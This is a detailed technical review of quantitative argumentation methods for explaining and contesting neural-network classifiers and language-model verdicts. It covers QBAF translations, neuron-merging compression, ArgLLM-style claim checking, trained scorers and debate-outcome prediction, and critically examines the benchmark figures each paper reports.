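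Berman reviews several ways to recover a general rule from a complex classifier and finds a problem with each. A simpler model trained to imitate the classifier may arrive at its outputs differently. A decision tree has exact rules, one for each path through its branches, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so each rule covers very few people. Some systems add outside knowledge, such as that lenders prefer short loans because borrowers are more likely to repay them. This may be true of lenders but unrelated to why the classifier favours short loans.

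Two classifiers can also agree on every input while computing their outputs differently. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs must give both classifiers the same explanation. Some researchers regard this as a virtue, since the explanation then depends only on what the system does. Albini and colleagues disagree in part, because differences in the internal workings can be useful to someone debugging the system.

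## Reading a neural network as an argument graph

A neural network already forms a graph. In a *multilayer perceptron*, the simplest common kind, neurons are arranged in layers, and links run from each layer to the next. The first layer holds the input features, the last holds the output, and the layers in between are hidden. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their links, adds the results to a constant called its bias, and passes the total through an activation function. If this is the logistic function, each neuron is in effect a small logistic regression, and its output, called its activation, lies between 0 and 1.

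Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that a perceptron of this kind is a QBAF under a suitable scoring rule. The translation goes piece by piece:

| In the network | In the argument graph |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Link with a positive weight | Support |
| Link with a negative weight | Attack |
| Bias | Base score |
| Activation | Strength |

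### Scoring one neuron

Write b for an argument's base score, and let each attacker or supporter have a strength s and a link weight w, which is negative for attackers. The rule first adds up the weighted strengths:

E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

The argument's strength is then

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = ln(b / (1 − b)) + E.

The logarithm turns the base score back into a bias. A base score of 0.5 gives a bias of 0, and a base score of 0.2 gives a bias of about −1.39.

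For example, an argument might have a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.9 whose link has weight 2, and an attacker of strength 0.6 whose link has weight −1.5. The supporter adds 1.8 and the attacker subtracts 0.9, so z is 0.9 and the argument's strength is about 0.71. A neuron with a bias of 0 and the same inputs would have the same activation. With a base score of 0.2, the same two links would give the argument a strength of 0.38.

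A perceptron has no loops, so a program can score the arguments in one pass from the inputs to the output. This is the same calculation as running the network, and each argument's score is its neuron's activation. The bank could choose between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy before, but here it needs a rule that reproduces the network's arithmetic. Potyka found that this rule satisfies the standard formal properties for scoring arguments almost perfectly, and better than some rules designed for argument graphs. The exceptions involve arguments with a base score of exactly 0 or 1, whose scores never change.

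The match is less exact for ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Biases of −1 and −3 both become a base score of 0, so the bias can't be recovered from the base score. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, give an inverse for ReLU that turns 0 back into 0, which would lose every negative bias. A ReLU graph is exact only if it stores the biases separately.

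### What the hidden arguments add

Hidden arguments can represent interactions that no single warrant could describe. Consider again the loan classifier that counts a pay rise in favour of applicants in long-term jobs but against those who have just changed employer. A perceptron could do this with two hidden neurons:

- Neuron A has weights of 10 from "pay rise" and 10 from "new employer", and a bias of −15. It is active only if both are true.
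- Neuron B has weights of 10 from "pay rise" and −10 from "new employer", and a bias of −5. It is active only for a pay rise without a change of employer.

A supports refusal with a weight of 2, B attacks it with a weight of −2, and refusal has a base score of 0.5. For an applicant with a pay rise, refusal has a strength of 0.12 if the job is long-term and 0.88 if the employer is new. The pay rise supports both hidden arguments, and the job determines which of them is active. An applicant who saw this graph would know not to change jobs before reapplying.

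Trained networks are rarely this small or neat. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) generated graphs shaped like perceptrons for small yes-or-no classification problems. One with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons and a single output has 65 arguments and 904 links. The exact graph is a complete and faithful explanation of the network, but Potyka concedes that the translated networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density".

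### Merging neurons that behave alike

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, shrink the network before translating it. Their method, SpArX, has four steps:

1. Run a dataset through the trained network and record the activation of every hidden neuron on every example.
2. Within each hidden layer, group the neurons whose activations are similar across the examples.
3. Replace each group with one merged neuron. Its bias and incoming weights are the averages of the group's, and its outgoing weights are the group's totals.
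4. Translate the smaller network into an argument graph by Potyka's method.

The inputs and outputs stay as they were. Suppose two hidden neurons have activations of 0.80 and 0.84 for some applicant, and their links to the output have weights of 1.0 and 1.4. Together they add 1.98 to the output's total. Merging them gives a neuron with an activation of about 0.82 and an outgoing weight of 2.4, which adds nearly the same amount, 1.97.

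This version is global because it weights all examples equally. A local version explains one decision by giving more weight to examples that resemble the case being decided. The merged graph then describes how the network treats similar applicants, and may not accurately describe how it treats everyone else.

SpArX comes with two measures of how much the merging distorts the network. Both add up squared errors, so lower is better and 0 is a perfect match.

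- *Input-output unfaithfulness* compares the outputs of the original and merged networks on each example.
- *Structural unfaithfulness* compares each original hidden neuron's activation with that of the merged neuron that replaced it.

Rago reports that SpArX was more faithful than its baselines. One baseline, LIME, has no hidden layer and so cannot be structurally faithful.

But the structural measure covers only the arguments, not the links. Suppose the two neurons above had outgoing weights of +3 and −3. One would strongly support the output and the other would strongly attack it, and they would nearly cancel, with a net effect of −0.12. The merged neuron's outgoing weight would be 0, so both links would vanish from the graph and a reader would not see the conflict. The structural error in that layer would still be about 0.0008, and the output would barely change.

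### Compressing one layer at a time

SpArX groups the neurons in every layer by their activations in the original network. But merging the first layer slightly changes the values the second layer receives, and these errors can build up across layers. Kim and Lee's method, ILLC, merges the first layer, runs the data through the partly merged network, and uses the resulting activations to group the second layer. It repeats this for each remaining layer, so each grouping takes account of the errors from earlier merges.

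Kim and Lee compared the two methods on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples, compressing each network by 80%. These are some of the global results.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Input-output error, SpArX | Input-output error, ILLC | Structural error, SpArX | Structural error, ILLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.1811 | 0.1666 | 1.4727 | 1.3671 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.0337 | 0.0137 | 0.8394 | 0.7825 |
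| 20 × 100 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 | 0.4342 | 0.4084 |
| 5 × 500 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.3335 | 0.3327 |
| 20 × 500 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.2621 | 0.2604 |

ILLC was never worse than SpArX in the global tests, but most of its structural gains were small. Input-output error fell from 0.0131 with SpArX to 0.0104 with ILLC. Kim and Lee call this a 26% improvement, but they calculate it relative to ILLC's error. Relative to SpArX's, the reduction is 21%. In the local tests, ILLC's structural error was slightly higher than SpArX's for two of the nine networks. Errors also rose again in some layers, because a distortion in one layer can grow in the next before the method corrects it.

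Neither method makes networks of this size readable. Kim and Lee measure "cognitive complexity" by multiplying together the numbers of merged neurons in the hidden layers, which gives the number of routes through them. If 20 neurons remain in each of 20 layers, there are about 10²⁶ routes. ILLC makes the compressed graph somewhat more accurate but no smaller.

### How well the links survive

In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025) tested whether merging affects which parts of the graph look important. They scored each argument by how sensitive the output is to its base score, and each link by its average effect on the output over different subsets of the links. For each network, they averaged the original scores within each merged group and compared the averages with scores computed directly on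 the merged graph. The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-scoring arguments or links that stayed in the top ten.

| Dataset | Arguments, 20% compression | Arguments, 80% compression | Links, 20% compression | Links, 80% compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 58 | 73 | 28 | 39 |
| Diabetes | 82 | 59 | 25 | 49 |
| Cancer | 78 | 60 | 27 | 28 |
| COMPAS | 88 | 60 | 31 | 62 |

Even light compression loses most of the important links, though most of the important arguments survive. The better figures for links at 80% may partly reflect how few links are left to rank. The two halves of the table also come from different networks. Scoring links is so slow that Peacock and colleagues used layers of at most 10 neurons for it, compared with up to 100 for arguments. Both kinds of score ignore the sizes of the link weights, so they describe a simplified version of the graph. Still, the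 lack of reliable links makes the merged graph hard to read as a set of arguments, and closer to a list of important neurons.

It also matters for contestability. Peacock and colleagues looked for changes to the merged graph's link weights that would produce a desired output, then spread each change evenly over the original links. These changes moved the original network's output in the right direction in roughly 80% to 99% of cases, but produced the desired output in only 2% to 21%. A challenge that succeeds on the merged graph will therefore usually not change the original network's output enough.

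### Filters as arguments

Convolutional networks, which are common in image classification, have larger units than single neurons, called *filters*. Each filter scans the whole input for one kind of pattern, such as a texture in an image or a short phrase in a text. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) treats each filter as an argument, placed between the input and the predicted class in the graph.

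Albini and colleagues' text classifier reads up to 150 words of a news article, applies 20 filters that each cover two to four words, and assigns the article to one of four topics. They find the links with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted class's score backwards among the neurons that contributed to it. A filter supports the class if its share is positive and attacks it if the share is negative, and the size of the share is the strength of the link. The same procedure then links each filter to the words that affected it.

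Rago shows an example in which the predicted topic is "Business" and one filter roughly represents military terms. Some words in the article support this filter, which attacks "Business". A list of word weights could show that those words counted against the label, but not that they did so together as a military theme. The reader can click on the filter to see the words behind it.

The full graph for one article had 73 arguments, so Albini and colleagues display only the three strongest supporting arguments and the three strongest attacking arguments. They describe the filters as "basically 'black-boxes'" to users, so they represent each one with a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it most.

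The image version explains VGG16, a well-known network that distinguishes 1,000 classes. The arguments are the pixels, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer, and the predicted class. Partly for simplicity, the graph has supports but no attacks. An explanation of why a picture shows a dog therefore cannot include any reason to think it doesn't. Rago and colleagues describe a related method for image classifiers in which an argument may represent any set of neurons in a layer.

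Albini and colleagues also found evidence that the hidden layers are worth explaining. They examined pairs of similar inputs, such as a sentence and its translation into French and back, for which the predicted probability changed by less than 5%. The hidden activations still differed by 19% to 41% on average.

They tested the text explanations on 72 crowdworkers, who found them understandable and accepted them about as readily as those from LIME and SHAP, or more so. But the test used only articles that the classifier had labelled with a probability above 0.95, so it can't show whether a filter graph helps people notice a doubtful label. In any case, acceptance measures how persuasive an explanation is.

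### Whether a hidden argument means anything

Potyka's theorem concerns arguments only in Dung's formal sense, in which anything that attacks something else can be an argument, including a neuron. An argument in the ordinary sense makes a claim that somebody could dispute, and the theorem does not show that neurons do this. Gould and Toni (2026) object in *Deep Arguing* that this reading of a perceptron "does not translate the representation of hidden neurons to meaningful concepts".

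A neuron may not have one stable meaning. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so a feature is more plausibly a pattern across many neurons than a single neuron. Each neuron then takes part in several patterns. Merging neurons that are active together might combine parts of one feature, but it can't separate the features that a single neuron mixes. A filter is more likely to have a stable meaning because it detects the same pattern everywhere, though it can mix features too.

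A label doesn't solve the problem by itself. SpArX's merged neurons can be labelled with word clouds of their most important input features, but "income, age, missed payments" only lists a neuron's inputs and makes no claim about the applicant. A label based on the examples that activate a neuron most may also be wrong for other examples. If the military filter also responded to the word "strike", it would count against "Business" in an article about a labour dispute, and a reader relying on the label would get the wrong reason. Measuring structural faithfulness would not reveal this mistake, because the measure compares activations and doesn't use the labels.

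Gould and Toni avoid unnamed arguments by using training examples, instead of neurons, as arguments. In their system, each labelled example supports examples with the same label and attacks those with a different one. A neural network sets the base scores and the weights of the links. A new image attacks the examples that are irrelevant to it, which weakens them. The system computes the arguments' strengths with a version of Potyka's rule and predicts the class whose argument ends up strongest. A person can look at a picture of a cat and dispute whether it resembles the new image, which is impossible with an unlabelled neuron. The system was about as accurate as ordinary networks. However, the network that decides how strongly one picture attacks another is as opaque as before. The method also can't explain an existing classifier, because the argument graph has to be part of the system from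 the start of training.

### Transformers

Rago wrote in 2024 that he knew of no argumentative abstraction of the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Potyka's translation doesn't carry over directly because a perceptron's link weights are fixed after training, whereas a transformer computes new weights for every text through a mechanism called attention, which controls how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the earlier ones. Many transformers contain small perceptrons inside each layer, but translating only those would leave out the attention that connects them.

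The closest attempt since then is by Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, who build an argument graph for a language model's answer to a true-or-false question. It works as follows:

1. Take the last five or six tokens of the prompt, which come after the claim in question. Each token's internal state at each layer, except the final one, is an argument.
2. Convert each state into probabilities for "True" and "False", using the matrix that the model normally applies to its final layer to choose a word. Rescale the result to a base score from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and adjust it for how much the token matters.
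3. Link the arguments from left to right within each layer, and link the last argument in each layer to the last one in the layer above. A link is a support if the two arguments have the same sign and an attack if they don't.
4. Score the graph. The sign of the last argument in the top layer is the verdict.

The scoring rule is new. If E is the sum of the strengths that reach an argument with base score b, its strength is

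tanh(E) + b(1 − tanh|E|),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An argument that leans slightly towards "False", at −0.2, and receives 0.5 from its neighbours ends at 0.35, on the side of "True".

Chen and colleagues tested this on six datasets with three open-weight models. The graph's verdict matched the model's answer 83.6% of the time for Llama-8B, 92.4% for Mistral-7B and 96.6% for Llama-13B. A plain majority vote matched the model's answer 80.0%, 92.3% and 87.9% of the time, so the argument structure helped clearly with Llama-13B, a little with Llama-8B and hardly at all with Mistral-7B.

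This agreement concerns only the verdict, and there is good reason to doubt that the links match the model's computation. Chen and colleagues designed the links instead of reading them from the model. When they added links from each argument to every later one in its layer and to those at the same token in all higher layers, the agreement for Llama-8B fell from 84% to 48%, even though a real transformer is densely connected in much this way. The sparse graph seems to do well because it combines the readings well, not because information in the model follows those paths.

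The conversion in the second step also affects the results. A version trained to make the middle layers' readings match the final layer raised the graphs' agreement with the model's answers from 87% to 93% on three datasets. But it made the graphs much worse at revealing factually wrong answers. Their detection score fell from 87 to 67, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

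Chen and colleagues call their graph a surrogate and acknowledge that it is not significantly more faithful than simpler methods, such as reading a verdict from a single internal state. It also handles only true-or-false answers. No one appears to have translated a transformer exactly into an argument graph, as Potyka did for perceptrons.

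## Language models that generate arguments and compute a verdict

A system builder can avoid translating a transformer by moving the decision out of it and into a short calculation. Freedman and colleagues' ArgLLM, the claim-checking system from the first section, does this, and several later systems change one part of its design.

### One claim from start to verdict

ArgLLM labels a claim true or false in four steps:

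1. Two prompts ask the language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model can answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument.
2. Another prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid. The answer becomes the argument's base score.
3. A fixed rule, DF-QuAD in the main experiments, computes the claim's strength.
4. If the strength is above 0.5, the verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "false".

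This produces a graph of depth 1. For a graph of depth 2, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of the first two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The claim also needs a base score, which ArgLLM either sets to a neutral 0.5 or gets by prompting the model for its confidence in the claim.

One of Freedman and colleagues' examples is the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", which they gave to Mixtral, an open-weight model. Asked directly, Mixtral answered "false", and it gave the same answer after a chain of thought. For ArgLLM, it wrote a supporting argument that Kepler's works were once controversial, with a base score of 0.85. Its attacking argument began "Without access to precise historical records" and had a base score of 0.70. If the claim starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of

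0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575,

so the verdict is "true". Freedman and colleagues report a strength of 0.75, which DF-QuAD would produce if the claim started at about 0.71.

Neither argument is strong, because censors leave many controversial books alone and a lack of records is a reason to doubt either answer. But a reader can see both arguments and their scores, and can object to them.

### Contesting the verdict

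If a user decides that controversy is weak evidence of a ban and lowers the supporting argument's base score, the effect depends on the claim's initial score.

| Base score of the supporting argument | Claim starts at 0.5 | Claim starts at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.58, true | 0.75, true |
| 0.60 | 0.45, false | 0.64, true |
| 0.40 | 0.35, false | 0.49, false |

A modest correction is enough to change the verdict if the model starts out neutral. If the model already leans towards "true", the user has to lower the score to about 0.40, even though the objection is the same.

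In Freedman and colleagues' example of a successful challenge, ArgLLM had labelled a true claim false. The user noticed a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true". In another example, the user changed the verdict by adding a supporting argument. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website where people can do both. The site has a slider for each base score and buttons for adding arguments, and users can upload documents for the model to draw on. They can also choose the scoring rule, and that choice alone can decide the outcome, as it did for the refused loan.

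Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, a challenge that raises the base score of an argument in favour of the claim cannot lower the claim's strength, and one that raises the base score of an argument against the claim cannot increase it. The same holds for challenges that add arguments. An argument counts as being in favour if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, so an argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers is in favour of the claim.

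This guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size. Under DF-QuAD, a challenge may have no effect, for instance if another argument on the same side already has a strength of 1. Quadratic energy offers a stricter guarantee that every challenge moves the score, except in some extreme cases. But a score can move without crossing the threshold, as when the loan applicant's reply weakened the case for refusal under quadratic energy and the bank still refused the loan.

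The guarantee also applies to bad challenges, so a user who lowers the score of a sound argument moves the verdict as reliably as one who spots a fallacy. A bank using such a system would still need someone to decide which challenges to accept.

### What the calculation guarantees

Anyone with the graph, the base scores, the rule and the threshold can recompute the verdict and get the same answer. But the graph is faithful only to this calculation, not to the language model's own workings. Mixtral rejected the Kepler claim when asked directly, while ArgLLM accepted it using arguments and scores from the same model. The graph explains ArgLLM's verdict but not Mixtral's direct answer. It also doesn't explain why the supporting argument received 0.85 rather than 0.65, because that score came from the same opaque network that produces the rest of the model's text.

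The calculation can't detect a bad input either, so a verdict can follow exactly from the graph even when the base scores are skewed. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, point out that someone with an agenda could supply base scores that favour particular conclusions and then present the output as reasoned argument.

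Missing arguments are harder to spot than bad scores, because the graph contains only the arguments the model generated. Their range can be narrow, as a later section discusses, and the prompt can narrow it further. ArgLLM's original prompt instructed the model to offer an argument only if the claim had some probability of being true, even when the task was to attack the claim. A model that treated a claim as certainly false could therefore answer "N/A" instead of attacking it. Zhou and colleagues noticed the mistake and corrected the wording.

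### Where the base scores should come from

Language models are often overconfident about their own output, which is a reason to doubt the scores a model gives its own arguments. Zhou and colleagues compared this self-scoring with three more elaborate methods, each of which has the model generate ten texts and infers the model's confidence from how well they agree. Semantic entropy groups the texts by meaning and measures how the model's probability is spread across the groups. Eccentricity and LUQ use a second model to determine which texts imply or contradict each other.

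The researchers ran ArgLLM with three language models on three sets of 500 claims, using both depths and both ways of setting the claim's base score, which made 36 combinations. They had no correct scores for the arguments, so they judged each scoring method by the accuracy of the final verdicts. Asking the model directly gave the best accuracy in 25 combinations and was not significantly worse than the best in the other 11. Its largest lead over the next best method was 14.6 percentage points, and its largest deficit was 2.8. LUQ was best, or tied for best, in 10 combinations.

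Zhou and colleagues suggest that agreement is hard to measure between long, contentious texts. Agreement may also be poor evidence of quality, because a model can write the same bad argument ten times. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the alternatives because the researchers had to convert those methods' raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1 by ranking them. The models were small and each experiment ran only once. Still, the simplest method takes the least compute, and these results don't justify using the others by default.

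Scores from the best of the four methods can still be inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues computed Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a claim's strength and its truth, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower is better, and a system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. With direct scoring, GPT-4o mini scored between 0.135 and 0.225. Gemma 2 scored between 0.297 and 0.353 on medical claims, which is worse than always answering 0.5. A strength of 0.9 therefore can't be read as a 90% chance that the claim is true.

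The claim's own base score may be the most influential. The table gives some of the accuracy percentages that Freedman and colleagues report for ArgLLM at depth 1. TruthfulClaim tests common misconceptions, StrategyClaim tests multi-step reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions.

| Claims and model | Model asked for a verdict | Model asked for its confidence | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, estimated start |
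|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, Mixtral | 77 | 77 | 72 | 81 |
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

When the claim starts with a neutral score, the arguments alone determine the verdict, and ArgLLM is less accurate than asking the model directly. When the starting score is estimated, ArgLLM is about as accurate as using the model's confidence in the claim, and at best four points better. Much of ArgLLM's accuracy therefore seems to come from the starting score, the only number in the graph with no argument behind it, even though the system is meant to give reasons.

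### Retrieved evidence and contests between arguments

ArgLLM's arguments come from the model's memory, so a reader may have no way to check them. ArgRAG, which Yuqicheng Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses retrieved documents instead. According to Han and colleagues, each retrieved passage becomes an argument with a base score of 0.5. A language model labels how the passages relate to the claim and to each other, and the quadratic energy rule is used to compute the claim's strength. The continuous version of the rule handles loops in the graph, which can occur because passages can attack each other.

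A user can look up a passage to check whether it is genuine. But the language model still determines which passages count as conflicting, and the equal base scores give a rumour the same starting strength as an official report.

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, change the scoring instead. They argue that a model compares two arguments more reliably than it scores one in isolation. In ART, a judge model sees every supporter paired with every attacker and picks the more persuasive argument in each pair. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from their wins and losses, then gives each argument a rating θ such that argument i beats argument j with probability

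θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

ART averages this rating with the argument's base score, then computes the claim's strength with a rule like DF-QuAD. Suppose one supporter and one attacker both have a base score of 0.8. In ArgLLM they would cancel out. If the supporter wins their only contest in ART, its rating is 1 and the attacker's is 0, so their averaged scores are 0.9 and 0.4. A claim that started at 0.5 then rises to 0.75.

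With one argument on each side and a neutral start, a single contest practically decides the verdict. The base scores could offset the result only if the losing argument had a base score of 1 and the winning argument 0. The judge chooses the more *persuasive* argument, which may be the better written one rather than the correct one.

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ART consistently beats direct prompting, chains of thought and ArgLLM, but their results don't support this for the largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B. With that model, ART's contests did better than ArgLLM's scoring on three datasets but worse than direct prompting. Direct prompting scored 76.0%, 81.0% and 81.6%, ART scored 69.0%, 75.8% and 79.4%, and ArgLLM scored 67.7%, 68.4% and 68.4%.

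ART outscored smaller models asked directly, but it used a larger model to judge the arguments. With Mistral-7B writing the arguments and the 70B model judging them, ART scored 70.0% on questions that need several steps of reasoning, compared with 59.4% for Mistral-7B asked directly. The 70B model scored 81.0% when asked directly, so a user with access to it would have done better without ART. Adding a second layer of arguments lowered ART's accuracy further, to 63.0% on one dataset with the 70B model.

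### Corrections that carry over to other cases

A challenge in ArgLLM affects only one claim, so if the model makes the same mistake about the next claim, someone has to correct it again. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call this local contestability. Their system, ArgEval, aims for global contestability, where correcting one case can improve decisions about others.

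ArgEval builds its argument graphs before it receives any cases. Dejl and colleagues tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four sets of clinical guidelines, listed the possible treatments, and wrote a general argument graph for each one. Every argument has a condition, such as the patient scoring below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, the language model only extracts the relevant facts from the case description. A program then deletes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet, along with any arguments that depended on them, and scores the remaining arguments with DF-QuAD.

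In one case, ArgEval ranked a high dose of radiotherapy and surgical removal of the tumour above a more suitable drug. Elderly patients usually do better with a lower dose of radiotherapy, and the arguments against the high dose included this point, but the supporting arguments outweighed them. To address this, Dejl and colleagues made small changes to the base scores in the shared graph. The surgery error occurred because the model had not inferred that a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, met the conditions for ruling out surgery. The researchers fixed this by clarifying the descriptions of two of the facts that the model extracts.

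These corrections raised ArgEval's agreement with the reference recommendations from 80.1% to 87.8% across 3,240 pairs of patients and treatments. The same language model scored 87.75% when asked about each pair directly, with the guidelines in its prompt, but used more than ten times as many tokens.

The result is promising, but the test was favourable. Dejl and colleagues deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with room to improve, and they made the corrections themselves. The patients were artificial and differed in only five respects, including sex, which was irrelevant to the treatment. The scoring was lenient, since a score of 0.4 counted as agreeing with both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended". Without corrections, agreement ranged from 44% to 88% across versions, because a flaw in a shared graph affects every patient it applies to. A mistaken correction would spread in the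 same way, so a bank that changed a shared graph to satisfy one applicant would need to check how the change affected all the others.

### Training the generator and the scorer

The systems described so far use language models without training them for this task. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, do train them for it. Their method allows any number of arguments on each side, in a single layer, and always gives the claim a base score of 0.5, so that score adds no unexplained leaning. It also has a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between one third and two thirds. A strength of one third or less means "false", and two thirds or more means "true".

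The researchers train the scorer using the scoring rule, DF-QuAD, which is smooth enough that a program can calculate how a small change in each base score would change the claim's strength. The program adjusts the scorer to bring that strength closer to 1 for true claims, 0 for false claims and 0.5 for uncertain ones. Nobody has to supply correct scores for individual arguments. The researchers train the generator separately by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is highest when its arguments lead to the correct verdict.

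They tested the method on 750 claims from existing datasets and on 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. For AVeriTeC they report balanced accuracy, which gives the three verdicts equal weight. The last column shows how well the scorer ranked arguments of deliberately varied quality, where 1 means the ranking matched the intended order perfectly.

| System, using Qwen3-8B | 750 claims | AVeriTeC | Ranking of arguments |
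|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 0.635 | 0.454 | – |
| Asked directly, trained on labelled examples | 0.659 | 0.446 | – |
| Asked directly, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 | – |
| Arguments with untrained scorer | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 |
| Arguments with scorer trained on verdicts | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
| Scorer also trained on ranking and consistency | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 |

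Training the scorer made the argument-based system about as accurate as direct prediction, and its lead on the first dataset is within the margin of error. Training the generator helped much less. With an untrained scorer, generator training raised accuracy from 0.585 to 0.591 on the first dataset and from 0.406 to 0.426 on AVeriTeC, and it gave no further benefit when the scorer was also trained.

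The last column shows that the scorer with the best accuracy on the 750 claims was worse than the untrained one at telling strong arguments from weak ones. It had learned to produce numbers that lead to correct verdicts, and these need not be good judgements of the arguments. Extra training on ranking fixed this problem but lost the accuracy gain on those claims. A user who reads a base score as an assessment of an argument could be misled by the system with the more accurate verdicts.

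A verdict of "uncertain" can mean that a claim has strong arguments on both sides or that it has no arguments at all, because both kinds of claim end with a score near 0.5. Freedman and colleagues wanted to study the first kind, so they removed the AVeriTeC claims that lacked enough evidence.

They call their guarantee "procedural faithfulness", meaning that the verdict follows from the arguments, scores, thresholds and rule, although the arguments may be incomplete or wrong. They also warn that fluent arguments can make incorrect verdicts look more credible. Later sections cover experiments on whether this happens.

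### Predicting who won a debate

In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared several of these methods using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their first set of tasks was 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates, such as which side gained more support from an audience, whether the US Supreme Court found for the petitioner, or whether Wikipedia's editors deleted an article. The models received the transcript with the outcome removed.

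Han and colleagues' own method for this task, Qnt-Arg, differs from ArgLLM in three ways:

- It writes arguments from the perspective of each speaker in the transcript, where ArgLLM asks for arguments for and against the outcome in general.
- It scores the validity of an argument separately from the strength of its link to the claim.
- It starts the claim at a probability supplied by a *decision model*, which outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. ArgLLM started at 0.5 in this comparison.

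| Method | Accuracy across six datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, depth 1 | 65.69 |
| ArgLLM, depth 2 | 64.64 |
| Language model asked directly | 74.38 |
| Language model with chain of thought | 75.62 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 76.44 |
| Decision model asked directly | 76.99 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 1 | 78.32 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 2 | 78.41 |

ArgLLM did much worse than asking the same model directly. Its design suits a standalone claim, for which one good reason on each side may be enough. The winner of a debate depends on what the participants said and how others answered them, and a pair of newly written arguments can miss most of that.

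The speakers' perspectives account for only part of Qnt-Arg's lead. When Han and colleagues gave it a neutral start and a single score per argument, as in ArgLLM, its accuracy at depth 2 fell to 72.37%, almost eight points above ArgLLM's but below that of asking the model directly. The decision model's starting probability accounts for much of the rest of the lead. The whole argument graph adds 1.42 points to the accuracy of the decision model alone, or about 31 correct answers out of 2,186.

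The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. In one debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the decision model gave the side in favour a 38.5% chance of winning. The arguments raised this to 52.6%, which led to the correct verdict. Two of them were rebuttals objecting that the opponents' emotional anecdotes might not win over undecided listeners. Without these rebuttals, the figure would have been 49.2% and the verdict would have been wrong. But when the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

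Han and colleagues also gave the finished graph to the language model and asked it for a verdict. The model scored 75.07%, about three points below the fixed rule, which also kept the verdict traceable.

### Checking facts against conflicting sources

In fact-checking, the main question is often which source to believe. Han and colleagues' second method, Qlt-Arg, treats each retrieved passage as an argument and gives it a credibility score. If two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The method uses no support relations and computes no argument strengths. It finds Dung's grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments. The language model then writes the answer using all the passages, their credibility scores, and whether each belongs to that set.

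One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline said it had, but the body of the report and a correction in another publication attributed the tear to vomiting. Given only the passages, the language model answered "yes". Qlt-Arg gave the body a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacked the headline in the graph and the headline was rejected. The same model then correctly answered "no".

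The table gives accuracy in percent on three datasets, with five and then ten retrieved passages.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without passages | 78.6 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Language model with passages | 76.9 / 78.2 | 76.5 / 78.0 | 84.4 / 83.0 |
| ArgRAG | 68.7 / 68.7 | 63.5 / 62.3 | 81.0 / 79.5 |
| Qnt-Arg | 70.4 / 69.5 | 75.0 / 76.4 | 86.0 / 84.0 |
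| Qlt-Arg on every question | 79.1 / 80.3 | 75.9 / 77.9 | 81.0 / 82.0 |
| Qlt-Arg only when the graph rejects a passage | 77.1 / 78.4 | 78.0 / 80.5 | 87.5 / 84.0 |

In all six settings, ArgRAG was less accurate than the language model reading the same passages, and extra passages did not help. Its equal base scores explain only part of this gap. Replacing them with scores from a model raised ArgRAG's accuracy by 0.3 to 4.5 points, but it was still less accurate than the language model in every setting.

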